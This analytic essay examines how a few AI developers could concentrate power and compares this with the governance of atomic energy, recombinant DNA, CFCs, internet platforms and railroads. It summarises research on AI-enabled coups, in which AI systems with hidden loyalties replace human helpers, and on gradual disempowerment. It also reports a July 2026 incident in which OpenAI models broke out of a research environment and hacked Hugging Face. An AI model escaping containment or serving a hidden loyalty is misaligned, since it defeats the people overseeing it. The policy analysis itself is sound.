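If AI firms had structural power, they would shape the rules without having to ask for anything. This is very hard to test, because the clearest effect would be that lawmakers never draft a bill they otherwise would have.

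Governments' dependence on technology companies is better documented than its effects. Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024) describes a book by Marietje Schaake, who warns that technology companies have taken on roles in cybersecurity, policing, elections and defence that governments normally keep for themselves. Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), an interview about a book on Elon Musk, treats governments' deep reliance on his companies as part of his power. Neither source shows that a government gave up a rule because it needed a supplier.

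British officials are assessing what the country would lose without access to American frontier models, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. One reason is that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June 2026. The British government now points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI, so governments evidently try to reduce their dependence as well as giving in to it. The case also complicates the idea that AI firms hold the power, since the US government imposed the restriction.

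This theory depends on officials giving way to a supplier they need, which is doubtful. Companies also need governments for contracts, permits and courts, and governments still make the laws and can use force. For example, in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on how the US government could use its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

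Someone who believes in structural power could reply that Hegseth could make this declaration with little harm to the armed forces because other companies sell comparable models. If only one firm could supply the armed forces, the same declaration would mostly hurt them. This suggests that structural power depends on how many good alternatives a government has, and that even three or four competing suppliers would greatly weaken it. But citizens gain no democratic control when a minister punishes a company for refusing him, unless a court or legislature can check the minister.

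### A few systems that filter what citizens learn

Newspapers and broadcasters have always selected what citizens learn about politics. AI systems could do it for far more people at once:

1. Citizens increasingly learn about politics from AI systems, or from material that AI systems selected or wrote.
2. A few companies make the systems that most people use.
3. The way a company trains and instructs a system can tilt its answers.
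4. Citizens will not notice the tilt, or will not correct it from other sources.

A few companies would then influence the opinions that elections are meant to express.

Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that AI companies could deliberately use their products to brainwash their many users. He expects an assistant that has known someone for years to be far more persuasive than a video feed such as TikTok. He sees early signs of this in people's romances with chatbots and in the delusions that some develop while using them. Those cases show that some people are very susceptible, but they are weak evidence that a chatbot could change most people's politics. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to use AI as propaganda in their own favour.

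Democracy could also weaken without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine a culture in which AI systems select, interpret and write most of what people read. Social media companies already test variants of their products to find the most addictive ones. AI could search through far more variants of content, including conspiracy theories and polarising stories, before people developed resistance to them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that such a culture is not obviously bad in itself, but they fear that people would be much less able to steer it.

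Rival AI systems may share the same faults, which would limit the benefit of competition. A user who distrusts one chatbot can ask another, but the second may not be an independent source. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared its conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and this material became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from Meta.

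The premise that citizens won't notice or correct a bias seems the weakest. Most people also hear about politics from friends, television and people who disagree with them, and they may discount a machine's opinion.

Having only a few AI systems may make bias easier to detect. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and publish any bias they find, which is far easier with five systems than with five thousand. They could still miss bias that appears only in conversations with certain kinds of users, since those conversations are private. To find it, they would need the companies' own records.

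### States that no longer need their citizens

Elections are only one of the reasons why governments serve their citizens. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues describe voting as an explicit control on the state and this everyday dependence as an implicit one, and they suspect that people underrate the implicit control because no society has ever been without it. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens largely because they relied on them. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. The worry about AI is that these reasons could disappear:

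1. Governments serve citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service.
2. AI will take over most work, including much of the work of the state.
3. Tax revenue will then come mainly from companies that own or use AI.
4. Votes and laws will not protect citizens whom the government no longer needs.

Governments would therefore neglect most people, even if elections continued. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows and public services improve, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what the laws mean. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford basic necessities.

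Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. The title refers to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty. A state funded by oil gains little from good schools, because educated citizens add little to its income. Drago and Laine think that AI able to replace workers would put every state in this position. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have an economic reason to fund schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to manage it.

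Drago and Laine would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold if governments came to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as some countries rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that people without power can't count on keeping their comforts, in reply to people who expect AI to create so much wealth that concentrated power won't matter. They also give a historical example of technology changing who has power. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons went to a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely.

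This theory does not strictly require concentrated development, because a government that taxed ten thousand automated firms could do without its citizens as easily as one that taxed five. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people in general, including rich owners, could lose influence to AI systems, because firms and states that keep humans in charge would lose out to competitors that do not.

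In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out resistance. He points out that in *Gradual Disempowerment* each change reinforces the next while nobody mounts serious opposition. He expects political movements to form for and against AI, countries to diverge, and considerable conflict. Some of the conflict may come before the technology does, because people act on what they expect to happen.

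Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies profiting from automation will use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. This would make resistance harder just as people needed it more. Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, but a strike threatens an employer only while the employer needs workers, so resistance would have to come fairly early to succeed.

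### The comparison with oil states

The most doubtful premise is that votes and laws will not protect citizens whom the government no longer needs. Nobody can observe a fully automated state, so the best available test is what happened in states funded mainly by oil.

Drago and Laine borrow a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly more than $8,000 a person, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s onward. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear losing power. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would restrain a state equipped with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

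Norway did far better than either. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion. Drago and Laine contrast it with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people remain extremely poor despite vast mineral wealth. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions explain Norway's success.

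Studies of many countries have a similar problem. Oil-rich countries may have authoritarian governments for reasons that have nothing to do with oil, as Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). In an earlier draft (2008), they compared each country with itself over time and found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals undermines democracy. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and still found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found signs of a resource curse if they ignored each country's existing institutions, which suggests that those institutions explain much of the pattern.

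*Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) looks for the resource curse in Guyana, where it ought to appear if it exists. ExxonMobil found oil off Guyana's coast in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue in an ethnically divided country whose democracy was already fragile. Between 2018 and 2020, the ruling party delayed elections and then refused for five months to hand over power. But oil production had barely begun, and Swenson and Schmoll found that winner-take-all elections, ethnic division and the parties' weak commitment to democracy explained the crisis better than oil did. Their evidence comes partly from 11 interviews. Guyana has also had oil revenue for only a few years, so slower effects could still appear.

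In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson find no consensus that the political resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Drago and Laine need a stronger claim to show that AI would ruin established democracies. The research on oil suggests that AI revenue would help dictators stay in power, while a country with strong institutions might collect it safely. Drago and Laine accept part of this, citing a study in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided harm from oil, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. The evidence gives some support to the timing claim, since Norway had good institutions before it had oil money.

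However, the history of oil states tests only half of the theory. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but these states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can strike, leak documents or disobey. If AI replaced them too, the danger would be greater than that history suggests. On the other hand, an oil state can sell all its oil abroad, whereas many of an AI company's customers would lose their incomes. Drago and Laine answer that rich companies and states could trade mainly with one another.

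The comparison with oil also suggests that a government could live off AI profits more easily if five companies earned them than if thousands did. Swenson and Schmoll note that oil carries a higher risk than other minerals because it brings in more money and is easier to control. Guyana also has gold, but small and medium-sized mines produce much of it and smuggling makes it hard to tax, so gold never added much to government income.

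### Taking power without many helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more sudden danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and some of those others may refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.
3. A few people at the top of a company or a government could control the most advanced systems.

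A small group could then seize power where earlier attempts would have failed. Davidson and his co-authors identify three conditions that would make this more likely: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable models. Concentrated development would add to the risk because it would leave fewer rivals with equally good models to help expose or resist an attempt.

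The premise that governments depend on people's cooperation has considerable historical support. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or allow others to overthrow the government. Amodei raises the same concern about autonomous weapons, saying his main fear is having too few "fingers on the button".

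It is less clear that AI systems would do what the plotters wanted. The systems would have to be capable enough to replace thousands of people, and they would have to keep obeying while breaking the law. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI, since they could not easily use humans to control it. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control of the AI, exposing the public to both a coup attempt and an uncontrolled AI.

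Law and force protect people better against a company than against a government. Amodei writes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. A head of government already commands an army. In Amodei's ranking of who might misuse AI to take or keep power, companies come fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Transferring frontier AI from companies to a government might therefore make a coup more likely.

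People who favour public control would reply that governments answer to courts, legislatures and voters, while companies answer mainly to their shareholders. This argument holds only if those institutions can see what the executive does with AI and stop it. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee the most dangerous uses. Nobody can put a useful probability on a coup of this kind, because no past coup resembles it. But some precautions are fairly easy to take, such as requiring several people to approve a sensitive use and keeping records that outsiders can inspect.

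### The argument for having few developers

Concentrated development may also make AI safer. Inspectors can get to know a handful of companies far better than they could thousands. A company with few rivals can delay a model whose safety is in doubt without losing all its customers, and a dangerous capability is easier to contain while few people have it.

This argument gets some support from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added controls. Thousands of people running their own copies of a model could hardly have coordinated such a pause. However, OpenAI itself chose what to pause and for how long. Inspecting a few companies may be easier than inspecting many, but it still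 requires legal authority.

Sacks takes the opposite view, that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about single points of failure applies here too, because a flaw in one model affects everyone who uses it. A small group of companies may also agree more easily on what to ask of politicians, which would strengthen the first two mechanisms, influence through money and through dependence.

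Sacks adds that a regulator for AI would create long queues for approval and put America at a disadvantage against China. Kahn replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow plenty of rules. A restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier AI company, so the example shows only that regulation does not always concentrate an industry.

Safety and competition conflict less than they appear to in this debate. Inspectors could probably oversee five frontier companies nearly as well as one, and a government that buys from five can turn to the others if one becomes too demanding. So although safety is a reason to avoid having thousands of frontier developers, it is a poor reason to want only one.

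### An insider's view

In 2026, Amodei told an Indian podcast that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with a concentration of power in his own industry that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026). In August he wrote on X that AI's need for compute tends to concentrate economic power, and that open-weight models are only a partial remedy.

The investor Gavin Baker would rather distribute AI widely than regulate it in ways that concentrate it. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei replied that this is a "false choice", because governments can write rules that burden the most advanced companies more than their smaller challengers (The Tribune, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*). In September, Bolt (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that Amodei preferred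 joint governance to control by the government alone.

Amodei has a great deal at stake. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and by August the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Warnings about AI's power also advertise the product, and strict rules could help a company that is already ahead. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this claim complete nonsense.

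As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has little obvious reason to tell the public that AI companies could brainwash their users. His remarks are most credible where they go against his interest, as when he writes that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough to control AI companies. He is less credible in preferring joint governance to a government takeover, because joint governance would leave Anthropic with some of the control. Joint governance might still be better, because a government with sole control could misuse the most powerful systems more easily than a company could. But it would protect citizens only if the government and the companies checked one another, and they would have little reason to do so when they wanted the same thing.

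## Past technologies that were governed early or late

The theories of regulation depend on things that nobody has measured for AI, such as the chance that we couldn't abandon it once it was adopted. We can at least see the results of past attempts to govern technologies. The five cases here are atomic energy; recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing genes from one organism into another; chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans; internet platforms; and American railroads together with Standard Oil, which grew partly through secret railroad discounts.

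| Case | When people foresaw the harm | When binding rules came | What was already entrenched | What the rules achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 1944, before the first test | 1970, after the plans of 1946 failed | Five nuclear-armed states with tens of thousands of warheads | Probably fewer new nuclear states, but no disarmament |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971–74, before any product | 1976, for federally funded US laboratories | Very little | Research resumed under precautions, and the feared outbreaks never came |
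| CFCs | 1974, after four decades of use | 1978 for most US spray cans, 1987 worldwide | Refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and electronics | An end to nearly all production, and a slowly recovering ozone layer |
| Internet platforms | Liability for users' posts by 1995, the effects of social media much later | 1996, as a shield for the industry | Very little in 1996, billions of users by the time of later attempts | Room for sites to host and moderate posts, with few duties to prevent harm |
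| Railroads and Standard Oil | The 1870s | 1887 and 1890, but effective only from about 1906 | A national rail network and about 90% of oil refining | Limits on railroad rates, and the break-up of Standard Oil |

Five cases cannot establish a general law. People remember these cases because they went very well or very badly, and rarely remember an agency that quietly demanded a test and got it. Most of the events happened in the United States. The cases differ in so many ways that several explanations fit all five. Even the labels are debatable, since Section 230 could count as an early rule or as a decision not to have one. A society destroyed by a technology could not study what happened, so the historical record makes late action look safer than it is.

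Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat even the long atomic episode as roughly one observation, because a single large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend relying more on how people reasoned and bargained during it than on how it ended.

### Atomic energy and distrust between rivals

The Collingridge dilemma hardly arose with the atomic bomb, because its danger was clear from the beginning. In 1944, a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of a postwar arms race. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But many officials expected the American monopoly to last much longer, and one war plan assumed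 it would last until 1956.

The most detailed early proposal was the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials who oversaw it. The report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped draft, argued that inspections could never be enough. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a series of stages.

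Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it harsher. He insisted on guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and on a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. Neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposal. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council, the plan had failed by early 1947.

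Each side had proposed the order of steps that was safer for itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that his own government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check on anyone else.

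Inspection raised a similar problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers, and several American generals and newspaper columnists were arguing for a preventive attack at the time.

Historians disagree about how sincere either side was. Some regard Baruch's plan as propaganda from the start. Documents from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control, more than a year after he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy probably could not have rescued the talks. They think success would have required drastic changes, such as much less conflict over Europe and Asia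 or a Soviet Union content with junior status.

The episode supports the idea that early rules can fail when rivals distrust each other. But distrust alone doesn't explain the failure, because the superpowers still distrusted each other in 1968, when both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That treaty let the five states that already had the bomb keep it for the time being, and asked all other states not to acquire it. The Soviet Union also joined the agreement on CFCs. Distrust seems to make rules fail mainly when a country that keeps its promise could be ruined by one that breaks it. A treaty limiting military AI might have this problem, but a common rule on labelling chatbots would not.

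Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI may be harder to control than the atomic bomb was. Private companies build most AI, it is already used throughout the economy, and it is harder to monitor than nuclear materials. Hiroshima had also made the bomb's danger obvious.

### What the later nuclear treaty achieved

The NPT came into force in 1970. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, when Baruch's plan failed, and by January 2026 nine countries had an estimated 12,187 warheads, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. This is much worse than the drafters of 1946 wanted, but it may be much better than what would have happened without the treaty. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built a weapon while subject to the treaty's inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread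 of Nuclear Weapons?*

It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because countries that never wanted the bomb had every reason to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the problem by matching members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated a 1.14% chance that a member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member. The matching can't be perfect because governments hide their nuclear ambitions, but a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

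The treaty probably slowed the spread of the bomb, although it came too late to prevent the main arsenals. It is also under strain. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document, as they had at the previous two review conferences. The conference's president blamed several disputes, especially one over a sentence about Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

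### Is Asilomar a model or an exception?

People who want scientists to regulate themselves early usually cite recombinant DNA. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of gene splicing until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

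About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, with riskier work requiring more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. The guidelines were binding only on laboratories with federal funding, but companies largely followed them voluntarily. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

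This is close to what Collingridge recommended. The scientists acted while few people depended on the technology, and the NIH could easily loosen the rules when they proved too strict. But nobody knows how much harm the rules prevented, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it as a needless delay, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

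Critics' stronger objection to Asilomar is that the scientists chose which questions to discuss. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. But soon afterwards, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and had a panel of ordinary residents review them.

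About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for a reassessment prompted by the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They included social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists, and this time the agenda covered biological weapons. It also covered mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody can make such an organism yet, but 38 scientists had warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence of safety. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror life, so researchers can evidently still restrain themselves early.

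Much of the criticism around the anniversary echoed J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society who had argued ten years earlier that admirers of Asilomar wrongly treat it as proof that experts should identify the risks first and the public should react later. That seems a fair criticism of how people use the story, though a slower and more open process in 1974 might have begun only after the experiments had spread.

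Berg thought the conditions had been unusual. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised publicly funded scientists to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. In 1974 the field was small, hardly anyone was selling anything, and a single agency could enforce rules by withholding grants. Frontier AI has none of these features. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but no leading company did. Asilomar is probably a good model for research that is still mostly academic, such as work on mirror life, but a poor one for an industry with large revenues.

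### Why late rules worked for CFCs

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. By then companies had been selling CFCs for over four decades. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

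The original Montreal Protocol was fairly weak. It only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But its designers had made it easy to strengthen. Members could vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new agreement, and between 1990 and 1992 they moved to a full phase-out in rich countries by 1996. A fund helped poorer countries switch, and restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join. Production of the controlled ozone-destroying chemicals has now fallen by nearly 99%.

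The usual explanation for why governments agreed to limit CFCs is that there were few producers and substitutes existed. This is mostly right, but the substitutes came partly from the expectation of regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply them within about five years if governments gave customers a reason to buy them. Some researchers argue that DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to profit from the replacements, while Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, gave more credit to science and diplomacy. Both could easily be true, since a treaty is easier to negotiate when the largest producer expects to stay in business under it.

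Success also took luck and a long time. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If manufacturers had chosen bromine compounds, he said, the world might have faced a catastrophic loss of ozone in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for. Even with chlorine compounds, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until around 2066. The CFC case therefore offers little reassurance about harms that arrive faster or can't be reversed.

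How closely a late restriction on AI would resemble the ban on CFCs depends on what a government wants to remove. If the problem is a particular feature, such as a chatbot's tendency to encourage emotional dependence, the few producers could sell a version without it. But nobody has an obvious substitute for capable AI in general, so a late attempt to withdraw it would resemble the CFC ban much less.

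### How an early rule protected internet platforms

Congress regulated the internet early, in the industry's favour. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. The ruling seemed to punish companies for trying to remove harmful material. Congress solved this problem in 1996, before Google or Facebook existed, by passing Section 230 as part of a large telecommunications law. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what other people post on it, and it is also protected when it removes posts in good faith.

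Khoo (2026) argues in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* that the liability shield contributed to the platforms' unchecked growth, and that none of the American internet laws of the 1990s required transparency from platforms or safety measures for the general public. The shield's defenders reply that it also made Wikipedia, review sites and small forums possible. Both sides may be exaggerating the law's effect, since the same platforms also grew enormous in Europe, where companies could lose their protection if they knew about illegal material and left it up.

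Later attempts to revise Section 230 support the timing claim better than the original law does. In 2018 Congress removed the law's protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking and created a new criminal offence. Some sites closed sections to avoid legal risk, yet by early 2021 federal prosecutors had used the offence only once. Members of Congress introduced dozens of broader bills between 2019 and 2024, but none passed. Courts have done somewhat more to limit the protection. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendation of a dangerous video to a child.

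Reform stalled only partly because of lobbying by the platforms. Many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more, many Republicans wanted them to remove less, and thousands of smaller sites had come to depend on the law. The rule had become entrenched as well as the technology. The case also limits what we can conclude from CFCs, because a few companies dominated social media too, and this did not make late regulation easy. Users can't replace a platform as easily as a factory can replace a gas, because their friends and audiences are there.

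Legislators in 1996 sensibly addressed the problem they knew about, but they gave permanent protection to an industry whose later form they could not foresee. An expiry date would have forced Congress to reconsider that protection. Anyone who wants early rules for AI might copy the Montreal Protocol and make the rules easy to revise.

### How democracy regained some control over the railroads

In *AI's railroad to corruption* (Prospect, November 2026), Ethan Zuckerman argued that AI could bring back the politics of the American Gilded Age, the decades of rapid growth and corruption after the Civil War. Railroad building consumed 2.24% of American GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63% a year, although his total is higher than the companies' own figures. Zuckerman writes that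 the concentrated wealth of the railroad era became concentrated political power, which reformers took decades to reduce.

The record largely supports his account of how long railroad regulation took. Farmers in the Midwest persuaded several states to limit railroad charges in the early 1870s. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1877 but ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates and created a federal commission to enforce them. The courts then stripped the commission of most of its power, and by 1905 the railroads had won 15 of the 16 commission cases that reached the Supreme Court. Congress did not clearly let the commission set maximum rates until 1906, more than thirty years after the first state laws.

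Standard Oil lasted about as long. It controlled some 90% of American refining by around 1880, helped by secret railroad discounts that its rivals could not get. Congress outlawed monopolisation in 1890, but the federal government did not sue to dissolve the company until 1906. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld its break-up into 34 companies. By then new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had brought in competitors and cut Standard Oil's share of refining to roughly two-thirds. The same shareholders owned the new companies, and John D. Rockefeller became richer as the companies rose in value. The break-up therefore changed the oil market less than its fame suggests, though it showed that the government could dissolve the most powerful company in the country.

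Voters' anger was not enough to bring this about. *집권당 갈아치우는 분노만으로는 부족하다* (2026), a column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, points out that voters took 93 House seats from the Republicans in 1890 and handed the Democrats a record defeat in 1894, but governments of both parties kept siding with business. The Populists, a farmers' party, never won national power, but their programme had more influence. About twenty years later, reformers in the two main parties wrote two of its demands into the Constitution, a progressive income tax and the direct election of senators. Journalists also helped, as did merchants who resented the railroads' rates.

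Historians dispute whether the public won. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railroad executives had wanted federal regulation to stop price wars they could not stop themselves. His argument fits some of the later laws better than the Act of 1887, which banned the revenue-sharing agreements that many executives favoured. Albro Martin argued nearly the opposite in 1971, that after 1906 the commission kept rates so low that the railroads could not invest enough. The commission outlived its original purpose, controlling railroad rates long after lorries had ended the railroads' monopoly, until Congress lifted most of the controls in 1980.

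The delay did harm. About 100 people died in the railroad strikes of 1877, and in 1894 a Democratic administration sent federal troops to break the Pullman railroad strike. Even as control over companies improved, democracy narrowed in some respects. Zuckerman credits the reformers with increasing participation through the secret ballot and ballot initiatives, but turnout in presidential elections fell from almost 80% in 1896 to about 49% in 1920. Southern states took the vote from most Black men between 1890 and 1908, and women gained a constitutional right to vote only in 1920.

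The United States recovered a good deal of control over the railroads in three or four decades. Whether that is encouraging for AI depends on how closely AI companies resemble railroads. AI companies should be easier to resist, because a chatbot user can switch to a rival in minutes, while a farmer beside a single railway line had no choice of carrier. But the railroads always needed farmers' grain and workers' labour, which gave those groups leverage. If Drago and Laine are right about automation, citizens will have less of that leverage over AI companies.

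## AI laws and proposals from 2021 to 2026

Congress took decades to give railroad regulators effective power, but legislators started on AI much sooner. The European Commission proposed a comprehensive AI law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That allows a rough test of the timing claim. If the claim is right, rules written before people depended on AI should have been easier to adopt and keep than later ones. The European rules passed, but the most demanding of them still don't apply. In the United States, legislators became more willing to restrict AI as its use spread.

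### Europe's early draft

The Commission's draft of the AI Act sorted systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Suppliers of systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, would have to assess risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies would also have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and label deepfakes.

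Much of this remains sound. An employer who ranks job applicants with a 2026 language model can wrong them in the same way as one who used a simple statistical model in 2021, and the same rule covers both. The draft also included a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, at a time when most people had not yet used a good one.

Sorting systems by use also caused the draft's main gap. A supplier's duties depended on the system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, since it can write code, answer medical questions and draft speeches. The company that built such a model could have escaped most duties, while a small firm that turned it into a hiring tool would have had to meet them. EU governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT appeared, and their joint position of December 2022 covered general-purpose systems. But most of the work came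 later, when the EU, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it, "scrambled" to make the Act fit generative models.

The final EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

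The Commission had therefore foreseen many of the harmful uses but not the form the technology would take. This fits the Collingridge dilemma, but only mildly, because legislators could still correct the draft during negotiations.

### What Europe postponed and what it added

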